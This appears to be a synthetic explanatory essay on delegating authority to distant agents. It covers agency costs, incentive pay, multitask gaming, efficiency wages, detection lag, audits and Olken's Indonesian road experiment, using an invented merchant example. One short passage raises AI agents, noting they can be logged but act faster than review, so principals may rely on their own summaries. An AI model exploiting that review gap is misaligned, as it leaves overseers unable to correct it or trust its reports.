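# Delegating authority to distant agents, and how monitoring technology changes it

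## The principal-agent problem and why distance makes it worse

The principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates a task or decision to another, the agent, who has different goals and different information. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines the relationship as a contract under which one or more people engage someone else to perform a service and give that person some authority to make decisions. Shareholders stand in this relationship to managers, patients to doctors, clients to lawyers and landlords to sharecroppers. The agent may also be an organisation or an AI system.

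A merchant's overseas representative makes a convenient example, because almost every difficulty in the subject appears in his job. Suppose that a London merchant in the age of sail trades cloth for pepper at a port six months' voyage away. He cannot go himself, so he engages a representative who lives there, sells the cloth, buys the pepper and writes home to report what he did and what it cost. The representative can haggle hard or take the first price that a dealer offers. He can trade on his own account with the merchant's silver. He knows whether the harvest failed and which dealers cheat, and the merchant knows these things only from his letters. (The figures attached to this pair below are invented for illustration.)

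### Hidden action and hidden information

Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, sorted agency problems into two types. One is hidden action, which is something the agent does that the principal cannot observe, typically effort. It causes trouble only when the result depends partly on the agent's action and partly on something else. If the price of the cloth depended only on how hard the representative haggled, the merchant could tell from the price how hard he had haggled.

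Luck makes that inference unreliable. Suppose a diligent agent gets a good price on eight voyages in ten, because markets sometimes collapse whatever he does, and a lazy one on five in ten. A merchant who initially thinks the two equally likely should, after one bad result, still think there is about a 29 per cent chance that his agent was diligent (0.2 divided by the sum of 0.2 and 0.5). If he dismisses agents on that evidence, more than a quarter of those he dismisses will be diligent. Three bad results in a row would lower the chance to 6 per cent, provided that luck on each voyage is independent of luck on the others, but if a round trip takes a year, those results take three years to collect.

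Hidden information is what the agent knows and the principal does not, either about the situation or about the agent's own type. As Arrow points out, the principal may see the action and still not know whether it was the right one. The merchant may have proof that his representative paid 12 shillings a sack for pepper, but he cannot tell from this whether that was a good price that week or whether nutmeg would have been a better purchase. Arrow's example is a centrally planned economy, in which each factory knows what it could produce and has reason to understate it, since modest targets are easier to meet. Information about type matters when the merchant is hiring, because candidates know better than he does whether they are honest, much as buyers of life insurance often know more than the insurer about their chances of dying young.

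Economists also call the two types moral hazard and adverse selection. Both terms come from insurance, and Arrow thought they fitted only special cases. The distinction matters in practice because a complete record of the representative's actions would show the merchant what had been hidden, but might not include the facts he needed to judge whether those actions were justified.

### What the problem costs

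Jensen and Meckling define agency cost as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding (assurances that he will behave, or that the principal will receive compensation if he does not), and the residual loss, which is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would have served the principal best.

Suppose a perfectly faithful representative would earn the merchant £1,000 a year, and an unchecked one loses him £300 of it through slackness and private trading. The merchant can pay a second clerk £60 to keep separate books, and the representative can pay £20 to a guarantor who promises to repay any proven theft. The merchant could also keep an inspector at the port for another £50.

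| Arrangement | Monitoring | Bonding | Residual loss | Agency cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | £0 | £0 | £300 | £300 |
| Separate books and a guarantee | £60 | £20 | £90 | £170 |
| The same, plus a resident inspector | £110 | £20 | £60 | £190 |

The inspector would reduce misconduct, but he isn't worth hiring because he costs £50 and saves only £30. A sensible merchant therefore stops at the separate books and the guarantee. He accepts the remaining £90 of loss, which he knows is occurring but cannot trace to specific acts. Some remaining misconduct therefore does not prove that a principal has managed badly.

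The merchant still bears the £20 indirectly when the representative pays it. The representative will take the post only if it leaves him at least as well off as his next best job, so his salary has to cover the guarantee. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) makes the general point that the principal ultimately bears the burden of the agent's extra effort and risk.

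Jensen and Meckling use the word monitoring broadly, to include budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation. The word is more useful if it means only gathering information about the agent's conduct from something other than the agent's own unchecked report. A spending limit, unlike an inspector, can work without anyone observing the agent, and new technology changes the cost of inspection far more directly than the cost of writing a rule. Jensen and Meckling also observe that agency costs arise at every level of an organisation. The representative hires brokers and warehousemen whom he cannot fully control either, and the inspector is also an agent and may be bribed by the representative.

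### Where the theory came from

Adam Smith warned in 1776 that company directors, managing other people's money, would not watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners managing their own. Jensen and Meckling open their paper with this passage. Economists formalized the problem two centuries after Smith, drawing on work about insurance and how people should share risk.

*The Economic Theory of Agency* (Ross, 1973) set out the problem in a form that is still recognisable. The agent chooses an act without knowing how the world will turn out. The act and the state of the world together produce a payoff, and the principal pays the agent a fee that depends on that payoff. The principal chooses the fee schedule while anticipating how the agent will respond to it. Ross remarked that the problem would lose most of its interest if the fee were tied directly to the act, because the principal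 could then set it to force whichever act he wanted. The difficulty of monitoring the act prevents this, since watching the agent might be feasible in principle but still not worth the expense. On this view, the principal-agent problem depends on the cost of monitoring, so technology that makes monitoring cheaper changes the problem.

By Holmström's account, James Mirrlees, in work that circulated from the mid-1970s, was the first to study in general terms how to motivate an agent whose effort nobody sees. He simplified the mathematics by treating the agent as choosing among probability distributions of results, as in the example above, where a diligent agent gets a good price eight times in ten and a lazy one gets it five times in ten. Holmström built on that formulation in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). He traced the problem to the fact that people cannot write a contract on actions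 they cannot observe, and showed that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off if the contract uses it. Even a partial or noisy view of the port can therefore benefit the merchant, if it costs little enough.

### What distance adds

The theory so far applies even when the agent is nearby. A patient in the same room as a doctor still cannot judge how diligent the doctor is. Distance makes the problem worse in three separate ways, which are easy to confuse because they occurred together when principals relied on ships and letters.

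The principal does not see what the agent does. A merchant with a shop learns a good deal about his clerk by being there, at no extra cost. If the clerk is overseas, the merchant must pay to travel or to send somebody each time he wants to check on him.

The merchant also learns of the act late. If the representative starts skimming in January, even a letter that an honest bystander writes the same day reaches London in July. The detection lag, the time between the misconduct and when the principal can act on knowledge of it, is six months, and a letter of dismissal takes six more to arrive. Delay also makes instructions out of date. An order to pay no more than 10 shillings for pepper is based on prices that were six months old when the merchant wrote it and are a year old when the representative reads it. The merchant therefore has little choice but to tell the representative to buy as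 he thinks best, and this wider discretion leaves more room for hidden action.

Finally, the merchant cannot check the report, because it comes from the person whose conduct is in question. The representative can pay 10 shillings a sack, write 12 in the accounts and keep the difference. In London the merchant could ask a neighbour what pepper fetched that morning, but he has no one to ask at the port. Principals can have trouble verifying reports over much shorter distances too. Holmström's first job was at the Finnish company Ahlstrom, whose headquarters sent him round its factories to collect data for a large planning model that would guide investment. The factory staff wanted to know what numbers to give him so that their own plans would be funded. He came to doubt the data on technical and strategic grounds, and recommended abandoning the project.

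Historians of long-distance trade and empire describe the same troubles. *Employee Opportunism in Two Early Modern British Trading Companies*, a thesis on the East India Company and the Hudson's Bay Company, calls the distance and time separating London from the companies' employees perhaps their greatest managerial challenge. Hill, in *The Agency Problem of Empire*, describes British colonial governors as remote in both geography and communication time. Earlier historians had concluded that communication delays left chartered companies unable to control their managers at all. Carlos and Nicholas (1990), in *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*, reject that conclusion for the Hudson's Bay Company, which used employment contracts, control systems and a social structure suited to its aims.

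The three effects are separate, so a technology can fix one without changing the others. The table shows each of these arrangements as if the merchant could buy it, including some that were unavailable in his time.

| Arrangement | Does he see the act? | Does he learn sooner? | Can he check the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A telegraph that the representative uses | No | Yes | No |
| A second clerk whose books go home by ship | Only what passes through the books | No | Yes, if the clerk is honest |
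| A sealed recorder at the port, opened in London | Yes, within its range | No | Yes, for what it recorded |
| A live camera in the warehouse | In the warehouse only | Yes | For stock, but not for prices |

The telegraph cuts the delay from six months to a day, but the false entry of 12 shillings also reaches London in a day. The merchant can now ask questions while the pepper is still in the warehouse, and another trader at the port may wire home a different price. That second report would expose the lie, and the telegraph would make it arrive sooner. A merchant with no second source gets his agent's account faster, but it is no more reliable than before.

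### Observing the agent and communicating with him

These comparisons point to a distinction between technology that observes the agent and technology that carries messages. An inspector's visit or a sealed recorder gives the principal evidence of the agent's conduct that does not come from the agent. A telegraph or telephone carries instructions to the agent, and facts in both directions. The two kinds of technology can have opposite effects on how much authority the principal delegates. If the merchant can observe his representative, he can let him choose the goods, since any abuse is likely to be discovered. If the merchant can send instructions quickly but cannot observe, he is more likely to choose the goods himself and leave the representative to carry out the decision. He then decides in London using facts that the representative supplies, so a false report may do more damage than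 before.

These are tendencies, and a merchant who watches closely may well start to interfere. The same device can also serve both purposes. A telegraph line, for example, becomes part of a system of observation once an independent inspector uses it to send his findings. The device's effect depends on who supplies the information and what the principal does with it.

Sending facts to an agent strengthens the case for letting him decide, since a representative who receives London prices every week can choose better by himself. In *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues studied firms in the United States and seven European countries. Plant managers had more autonomy where the firm had enterprise resource planning, software that collects a company's data on orders, stock and production. Production workers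 had more autonomy where they had computer-aided design and manufacturing. Data networks and similar communication technologies were associated with less autonomy for both groups. Bloom and colleagues explain the first result by arguing that easier access to information lets people lower in a hierarchy acquire knowledge they would otherwise need from above. "Information" in this study means what the agent can find out for himself, so the findings do not settle what happens to his authority when the principal starts to watch him.

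For most of history, principals could not easily observe distant agents or exchange messages with them quickly, so they relied on pay, bonds, the threat of dismissal, trust and limits on authority. Railways, the telegraph, on-board computers, cameras and phones later made it easier to watch agents or instruct them. Who gained authority as a result, and whether agents behaved better, are empirical questions. With AI agents, meaning AI systems that use tools to take a series of actions on a delegated task, principals can record almost everything the agents do, but the agents act faster than people can review the record. A principal may have a full log of an agent's misconduct and still learn of it late, or rely in the meantime on the agent's own summary. The remaining question is which of the older methods would work on AI agents.

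## Paying for results when effort cannot be seen

A merchant who cannot watch his representative can still count the money that comes back, so one remedy for hidden action is to give the representative a share of it. The share gives the representative a reason to haggle, but it also exposes him to luck, because a market collapse cuts his pay however hard he worked. Most people dislike that risk and accept it only for higher average pay.

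### The linear pay model

Economists often weigh incentives against risk in a simple model that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom developed in the 1980s. Output x is effort plus noise:

x = e + ε

Effort e is in units of the output it produces on average. Noise ε is luck, which averages zero and has variance s² (a measure of how widely it spreads). The principal sees only x. Pay is a fixed sum a plus a share b of output:

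pay = a + b·x

Effort costs the agent c·e²/2, so each further unit is more burdensome than the last. He also dislikes risk, to a degree r, and values an uncertain income at its average minus r/2 times its variance. The variance of his pay is b²·s², so the job is worth this much to him:

a + b·e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·s²/2

One more unit of effort earns the agent b and costs him c·e. He therefore works until the two are equal, which gives e = b/c. The fixed sum does not affect how hard he works.

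The principal chooses the share knowing how the agent will respond. The fixed sum only moves money between them, and she can set it just high enough for him to take the job. She then keeps whatever the two gain together, so she wants the share that makes this joint surplus largest. The surplus is output minus the cost of effort and the cost of risk. With e = b/c it becomes:

surplus = b/c − b²/(2c) − r·b²·s²/2

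It is largest where its derivative, 1/c − b/c − r·b·s², equals zero. Solving for b gives the best share:

b = 1/(1 + r·c·s²)

At that share the surplus is b/(2c). The best share falls when luck matters more or when the agent minds risk more. It is also lower when c is high, because a larger share then exposes the agent to more risk for little extra output.

If the agent does not mind risk, r is zero and the best share is 1. He becomes the residual claimant, who pays the principal a fixed rent and keeps the rest. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that monitoring such an agent brings no gain, since he already bears the full loss from his own slacking. A young clerk sent abroad with no savings does mind risk, because a bad year would ruin him.

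Suppose that c = 1 and r = 2, and that a monitor would cut the noise variance from 2 to 0.5.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 2 | 0.5 |
| Best share | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Effort, and so average output | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cost of effort | 0.02 | 0.125 |
| Cost of risk | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| Surplus | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The principal should pay at most 0.15 for the monitor. If she bought it and left the share at 0.2, the surplus would rise only to 0.16. Most of the benefit comes from raising the share, which better measurement makes worthwhile, even though the agent's cost of risk ends up higher than before. A principal who could see effort perfectly would pay a fixed wage for an effort of 1 and gain 0.50, so even this good monitor recovers less than half of the surplus she loses because effort is hidden.

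In the model, pay rises in a straight line with output, which is not obviously the best arrangement. James Mirrlees found that under normally distributed noise the principal could come as close as she liked to the ideal result by setting a very lenient standard and a terrible punishment for missing it, because an extremely bad outcome is overwhelming evidence of slacking. Holmström, who calls the example extremely unrealistic, points out that this scheme stops working once the agent can follow his own results and adjust. A salesman with a monthly target may delay sales until the next month once he has hit the target or has no hope of hitting it. A representative with an annual target could hold back a cargo for the same reason. Under a straight-line contract, the next sale always earns him the same amount, so he gains nothing by delaying it.

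### Which information belongs in the contract

A monitor can reduce the noise without observing the agent. Suppose the merchant learns what other traders at the port received for their cloth. From those prices he can partly infer his representative's luck, though not whether the representative haggled. If the prices account for three-quarters of the variation in that luck, adjusting the representative's pay for them cuts the noise variance from 2 to 0.5, as the monitor in the example did.

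Holmström's informativeness principle covers both kinds of evidence. It holds that a further signal improves the contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that output does not already carry. In symbols, a signal y is worthless when the joint probability of x and y, given effort, splits into two parts:

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e)·h(y | x)

If, for a given output, each value of a signal is as likely when the agent works as when he slacks, a principal who knows the output can learn nothing more about the agent's effort from the signal. Paying the agent according to it would only add random variation to his income.

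In his 1979 paper, Holmström gives the example of a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The machine can also fail because of a component he does not maintain, so it is useful to find out which component failed and pay him more when the fault was not in his part of the machine. In burglary insurance, by contrast, if good locks make a break-in less likely but do not affect how much a burglar takes, the insurer learns nothing about the householder's care from the size of the loss. The insurer should therefore charge a fixed deductible for any break-in and cover the rest in full.

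Suppose a clerk at the port sends the merchant a very rough estimate of the representative's effort, with an error variance of 10, five times that of output. Combining the two measures optimally lowers the noise variance from 2 to about 1.67, which raises the best share to 0.23. The surplus rises by 0.015 to 0.115, so the estimate is worth having only if it costs less than 0.015. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb find that the gains from more precise signals shrink towards zero as the agency problem becomes less serious.

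Holmström also notes that the principal can save money by investigating only after a bad result, or at random. A merchant who sent an inspector to a distant agent only after a poor year would avoid most of the voyages and keep much of the benefit. The contract should also use information that arrives late, so the merchant has reason to hold back part of the agent's pay until after checking the accounts.

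The formula omits a drawback of comparing agents with one another. Representatives who know that the merchant judges them against each other may refuse to cooperate, or may agree that none of them will try very hard. An agent may also need payment for honest reporting. *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design* analyses an agent who must be paid both to produce a new project and to announce truthfully when he has produced it. What the contract should include then depends on the severity of the conflict between the two parties as well as on informativeness. An overseas representative is in much the same position, since he reports on his own work.

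### When pay draws effort away from unmeasured work

Besides selling cloth, the representative keeps the warehouse dry, extends credit carefully and stays on good terms with the dealers. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, extended the linear model to jobs with several tasks and found that the right reward for one task depends on how well the principal can measure the others.

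Their argument is clearest when the agent simply divides his time between selling and caring for the warehouse. He shifts hours to whichever task pays better, so he does both only if an extra hour pays the same in each. If the principal cannot measure care of the warehouse at all, an extra hour of it earns the agent nothing, and any commission on sales, however small, leads him to spend all his time selling.

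Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay, because up to a point they like being busy. An agent on a fixed wage might willingly work ten hours a day, dividing the time among tasks as the principal asks. A commission on sales might raise that to twelve hours, all spent selling. If neglecting the warehouse would ruin the business, the fixed wage is better, even if the agent does not mind risk. Holmström and Milgrom use this result to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, although they could easily write one into the contract. Commercial buyers often pay such bonuses because they can specify and check quality.

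US customs collectors in the nineteenth century illustrate the problem. *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* (Mastrorocco and Teso, 2023) lists customs among the two largest federal bureaus outside Washington between 1817 and 1905, and import duties among the two main sources of federal revenue. Part of a collector's pay depended on the volume of trade through his port. Where the duty was a percentage of the cargo's value, he could attract ships from other ports by undervaluing their cargoes. Washington could easily count the ships, but could not easily tell whether he had valued the cargoes correctly.

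An invented example shows how far the collector's interest could diverge from the government's. Ten ships a year call at his port and five at the next one, each carrying goods worth $10,000 at a duty of 20 per cent, so the government collects $30,000 from the two ports. The collector, who earns $10 a ship, begins to value each cargo at $7,000, and the other five ships move to his port. His fees rise from $100 to $150, while the government's revenue falls to $21,000. Paying him 1 per cent of the duties he collects would not have removed the incentive, because duties at his own port rise from $20,000 to $21,000 and his commission rises with them. The incentive is easier to establish than the amount of revenue lost in practice, because an undervalued cargo looked like any other in the books.

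In the customs example, the collector goes beyond neglecting his duties and improves his measured performance by doing something harmful. This can happen even when the measure contains no noise. Suppose an agent can raise measured output equally well by real work or by manipulation, each with its own effort cost of e²/2, and only the real work has any value. If he is paid a share b of measured output, he does b of each. The surplus is then b − b², which is largest at b = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Without the opportunity to manipulate, the best share would be 1 and the surplus 0.50, so rewarding a measure that also counts manipulation halves the largest possible surplus.

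Holmström describes two modern cases in his lecture. The American bank Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' sales every day, and as it tightened the targets, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, after federal law attached consequences to school test results, investigators found cheating on the 2009 tests in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They found 178 teachers and principals guilty of correcting pupils' answers. These cases show that strong incentives can produce fraud, but not how common it is, because people mostly write about the schemes that end in scandal.

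Besides measuring more, a principal in this position can reduce the reward for the measured task, so that the agent loses less commission by working on the unmeasured one. She can forbid distractions. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that such restrictions matter most when performance is hard to measure, so a merchant has more reason to ban private trading by a salaried representative than by one on a high commission. The principal can also split the job, giving one person strong incentives for the tasks that are easy to measure and another person weak incentives for the rest.

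### Why riskier settings often show more pay for results

According to the linear model, pay should depend less on results where luck matters more. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, collected the studies that tested this prediction. Of eleven on executives, three found the predicted pattern, three found the opposite and five found no clear relationship. All three studies of sharecroppers found that farmers kept a larger share of the crop where returns were riskier. Five studies looked at whether firms franchise their outlets or run them directly. Franchisees' income depends on their own results, while managers of company-owned outlets have much weaker incentives. Three of the five found more franchising where risk was higher, and two found no relationship.

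Prendergast's explanation is that uncertainty makes effort harder to measure and also leaves the principal unsure what the agent should do. His example is a construction firm with projects in Canada and Armenia. The firm knows how to do business in Canada, so headquarters makes most of the decisions there, checks that the project manager carries them out and pays him a salary with a small bonus. It knows little about Armenia, so it lets the manager there decide and ties his pay to the project's profit, because it has no other good way to tell whether he decided well.

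Suppose pepper and nutmeg look equally profitable to a merchant in London, and the profit on each varies independently around the same average with a standard deviation of £10. His representative can see which is better this season. If profits are normally distributed, the better spice will on average yield £5.64 more than one picked blindly (the standard deviation divided by the square root of π). If measuring profit properly costs £20 more than checking that the representative is busy, the merchant should tell him to buy pepper and pay him a salary. With a standard deviation of £100, the average gain rises to £56. The merchant should then let the representative choose and pay him by results, so that he picks the more profitable spice rather than the one whose dealer he likes.

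Prendergast leaves the agent's dislike of risk out of his model to isolate this effect, but he does not deny that risk still makes incentive pay expensive. The two effects work in opposite directions, so a study that compares risk with pay without recording how much authority each worker has will measure a mixture of both. *An Empirical Analysis of Risk, Incentives and the Delegation of Worker Authority* tested this directly. It found that workers had more authority in riskier settings, and that the evidence that risk weakens incentive pay became stronger once the analysis took authority into account. These results support Prendergast's explanation, but also suggest that the older theory was right about workers with similar authority.

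Other evidence is less favourable to Prendergast. He cites a study of sharecropping by Ackerberg and Botticini, who used farmers' wealth as a proxy for their ability to bear risk. After accounting for how farmers and contracts were matched, they found that wealthier farmers were more likely to rent their land outright and so keep the whole crop, as the theory of risk would predict. The measures of risk are also questionable, since many of the executive studies use the volatility of the firm's returns, which may not capture how little headquarters knows about the right decision. Dicks and Fulghieri (2024) separate risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not, and model how uncertainty about a division's productivity changes its manager's incentive to work.

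Prendergast's argument also depends on having a good measure of results. Sharecropping and franchising, where the evidence best supports him, have one in the harvest and the sales receipts. If the Armenian manager can doctor his accounts more easily than the Canadian one, paying him on profit may be worse than paying him a salary, and the relationship between uncertainty and incentive pay can reverse. Distance tends to combine uncertainty about what the agent should do with accounts that are hard to check, because a merchant who knows too little about a port to choose between pepper and nutmeg will often know too little to spot a false price.

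## Detection, delay and the threat of dismissal

A merchant who cannot rely on his representative's accounts may still learn of a fraud from someone else, and can then dismiss him. The threat of dismissal works only if the representative would lose something by leaving, so the merchant has to pay him more than he could earn elsewhere. Economists call such pay an efficiency wage. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) applied the idea to officials who might take bribes, and proposed monitoring them and paying them enough that they would be better off staying honest.

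In its simplest form, the agent stays honest if

p·V ≥ g

In this condition, g is what the agent gains by cheating, p is the chance that the principal detects it and dismisses him, and V is the value of what he then loses. The condition assumes that he keeps the gain even if caught and doesn't mind risk. If the job is worth £400 more to him than his next best one and he faces a 50 per cent chance of being caught and dismissed, he will resist any temptation up to £200. Because p and V are multiplied, the threat of dismissal has no effect if the principal never detects cheating or the agent has nothing to lose.

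Mistaken dismissals weaken the threat. Suppose the merchant dismisses half of the agents who cheat but also, mistaking bad luck for cheating, one in ten of those who are honest. Cheating then raises an agent's chance of losing his job by only 40 percentage points, so the same £400 deters gains of only £160.

### What the agent loses

The value of a job depends on the agent's alternatives. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, modelled an economy in which every employer relies on the threat of dismissal. If jobs were plentiful, a worker dismissed for shirking could quickly find another job at the same wage. Each firm therefore raises its pay to make its jobs worth keeping. At the higher wage, firms want fewer workers, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly even though all firms pay the same.

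Acemoglu (2024), in *Efficiency Wages*, derives the lowest wage that prevents shirking in this model:

w = z + e + (r + b·N/(N − L))·e/q

Suppose a worker receives £30 when out of work and effort costs him £10. The interest rate is 10 per cent a year, jobs end for reasons other than shirking at a rate of 0.2 a year, and a shirker lasts a year on average before the firm catches him. With 10 per cent unemployment, the firm must pay £61 to deter shirking. With 5 per cent, it must pay £81, because a dismissed worker finds another job sooner. Catching shirkers twice as fast would bring the wage back to about £61.

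An overseas representative who has learned the language and met the dealers at the merchant's expense can start his own business in the port as soon as he is dismissed. The threat of dismissal therefore deters him only if his salary is higher than what he would earn on his own.

A dishonest agent also values the job for what he expects to steal in future. Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2012), in *Corruption Dynamics*, call this the golden goose effect. They studied a rise in the statutory wage under India's employment guarantee scheme, which made it more lucrative for officials to claim wages for work nobody had done. They measured theft by comparing official records with their own household survey. They estimate that officials' wish to protect future takings reduced the total effect of the wage rise on theft by roughly 64 per cent. By the same logic, a merchant who announces that a strict inspector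 will arrive next year gives a dishonest representative less reason to be careful this year.

### What delay does to the threat

Suppose the representative earns £100 a year more than he could elsewhere, receives this premium at the end of each year, and has ten years left to serve. If he discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, the ten premiums are worth £614 to him today.

An agent who cheats continues to draw the premium until his recall arrives. A false entry may sit in the books for a year before they are sent home. The books then spend six months at sea, and the letter of dismissal takes another six to reach him, so the detection lag is two years. He keeps the first two premiums, worth £174, so dismissal costs him only about £441. If an honest inspector at the port could check the books every month and telegraph London, the lag might fall to a tenth of a year, or about five weeks,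 and dismissal would then cost him about £605.

At a 50 per cent chance of detection, these sums deter gains of about £220 with the old two-year lag and £303 with a five-week lag. Certain detection with the two-year lag deters £441. This merchant therefore benefits more from detecting everything late than from detecting half of it quickly. Cutting the lag to five weeks is worth as much to him as keeping the old lag and raising the chance of detection from 50 to about 69 per cent.

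The comparison changes as the representative nears the end of his service. The table gives the largest one-off gain that each arrangement deters.

| Years of service left | 50% detection, two-year lag | Certain detection, two-year lag | 50% detection, five-week lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £220 | £441 | £303 |
| 4 | £72 | £143 | £154 |
| 2 | £0 | £0 | £82 |

Faster news is slightly better than certain detection when the representative has four years left. With two years left, he will have finished his service before the recall arrives, so he has no premium to lose even if the merchant is sure to find out.

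A continuing theft also brings in more money while the news travels. Suppose a representative with ten years left must choose between never stealing and stealing the same amount every year until he is recalled or retires. If London has a 50 per cent chance of ever discovering the thefts, and a two-year lag when it does, the threat of dismissal deters thefts of up to £56 a year. Cutting the lag to five weeks raises this to £97, while making detection certain but keeping the two-year lag raises it to £254. Better detection still helps more, because a thief whom London never discovers can steal for the whole ten years.

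### Bonds and deferred pay

A bond protects the merchant in the final years. Suppose the representative deposits £400 in London before he sails, and the merchant returns it with interest at 10 per cent only after checking the last set of accounts. If news of a fraud arrives two years late, or after the representative has retired, he still loses the full value of his deposit. At a 50 per cent chance of detection, the bond deters frauds worth up to £200 throughout his service. Chartered companies took bonds from their employees for this reason.

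If there were no lag, the merchant could also keep £400 at stake at the start of every year by paying a premium of £40 a year and £400 on retirement. This would cost the merchant £400 per recruit in present value. Becker and Stigler pointed out that an employer could recover the cost by charging an entrance fee. A recruit who pays £400 to join, collects £40 a year and gets £400 back at the end has in effect posted a bond and received the interest on it.

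Few young clerks have £400, and those who do may worry that the merchant will falsely accuse them of fraud to keep it. The merchant can instead build up the bond by holding back part of each year's pay, but then a new recruit has almost nothing to lose. Akerlof and Katz found that, in several simplified cases, paying a wage premium cost the firm less than putting up with shirking early in the contract.

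### Random audits and heavy penalties

So far the chance of detection has been fixed, but a principal can raise it by paying for audits. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, studied agents whose income others can learn only by paying to verify it. His analysis helps explain why so many contracts are simple debt. Suppose the representative owes the merchant £500 a year and keeps the rest. In a good year he has no reason to understate his profit, since he owes £500 whatever he earned. The merchant needs to pay for an inspection only when the representative says he cannot pay, and then takes whatever the inspector finds.

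The principal does not need to inspect every such claim to deter false ones. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that the principal can do better by choosing at random which claims to verify. If a false claim gains the representative £200 and exposure would cost him £800, a 25 per cent chance of inspection is enough. If each inspection costs £50, this reduces the average cost per claim to £12.50. *Stochastic costly state verification and dynamic contracts* extends the analysis to a continuing relationship with an agent who dislikes risk, and also finds that the principal should verify with a probability below one.

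That model assumes that the principal can commit to the random checks. This may be difficult in practice, because if the checks deter all fraud, they never find any, and each £50 inspection then looks like a waste of money. Once the agent suspects that the inspections have stopped, fraud becomes tempting again.

The same arithmetic would allow very rare checks if penalties were very heavy, but such penalties cause problems. If exposure cost the representative £8,000, the merchant would need to inspect only one claim in forty, but the representative can't forfeit more than he has. Audits also make mistakes, and the merchant will have to pay recruits more if a mistake could ruin them than if it could only lead to a fine, even if the average loss is the same. And if taking £10 already brings the maximum penalty, a thief has little reason not to take more.

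*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* examines why firms watch their employees as much as they do when theory favours severe, rare punishment. It notes that ideas of fairness and constitutional limits require governments to make the punishment fit the crime. These constraints partly explain why public law enforcement relies on monitoring, but they apply less directly to a private employer whose main penalty is dismissal.

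Auditors are a further difficulty because they are agents too. If a truthful report would cost the representative £441, he will pay up to that amount to suppress it. An auditor who accepts £200 reduces the penalty for theft to £200. Worse, the auditor may demand the same £200 from an honest representative by threatening a false report. If honest and dishonest representatives pay the same amount, the audit no longer deters theft.

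The merchant can pay the auditor a premium too, replace him often, or compare his findings with a second source. Becker and Stigler also proposed having enforcers join victims in claiming compensation, so that an enforcer earns more by exposing an offence than by concealing it. But a large reward for exposing offences also increases the temptation to invent them.

### Scheduled inspection and complaints

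Victims of misconduct may be able to report it. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguished two ways in which the US Congress can oversee government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, then responds when they complain.

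McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress who want to win re-election will prefer alarms, because other people do most of the watching and their complaints direct Congress to the matters voters care about. A shortage of formal inspections would therefore not prove that Congress had neglected its duty. However, Congress also carries out a great deal of oversight that no complaint has prompted, which fits the argument less well. In *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik also presents an objection from the political scientist Rachel Potter, who argues that agencies respond to the procedures Congress imposes and, because they move first, can use those procedures to favour the outcomes they want.

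Complaints can expose an agent's misconduct when somebody other than the principal suffers from it, notices and can get a message through. A dealer may write to London if the representative cheats him, but will say nothing if he is helping the representative overcharge the merchant and sharing the proceeds. Similarly, shipowners had every reason to keep quiet when a nineteenth-century US customs collector undervalued their cargoes. A principal who relies entirely on complaints will hear mostly about harm to other people, and still needs inspections to discover theft from himself.

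Outside complaints may also make agents too cautious. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles Police Department as its example, argues that officials under external monitoring worry excessively about investigation. The alternative is internal monitoring, but the overseers are then biased against the people the agency serves.

### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

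*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested inspection and local participation in the same experiment, across 608 villages in East and Central Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. A typical village received about $8,800 for infrastructure, more than its ordinary annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the materials, hired the workers and accounted for the money at public meetings.

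The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 per cent of these projects. Olken chose subdistricts at random. After the budgets were final but before construction began, he told the villages in those subdistricts that the agency would certainly audit their projects. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

To measure theft independently, Olken sent engineers to dig ten core samples from each road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He used this information to estimate what each road had cost, then subtracted that from what the village claimed to have spent to find the missing expenditure. Some materials are lost in any construction project, so he built four short test roads to find out how much loss was normal.

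Missing expenditure on the roads was 27.7 per cent in villages without the extra audits and 19.2 per cent in those with them. This estimated reduction of 8.5 percentage points is somewhat imprecise. It is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level in the simplest comparison, and it falls to 4.8 points when villages are compared only within groups of similar subdistricts. But when Olken included small related works such as culverts, the reduction was about nine points whichever method he used.

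Nearly all the missing money came from villages overstating the quantities they had used, since prices were easy to check. The reduction was about the same in villages the auditors had already visited during construction as in villages still awaiting a visit, which suggests that the threat of an audit, rather than the auditors' corrections, changed behaviour.

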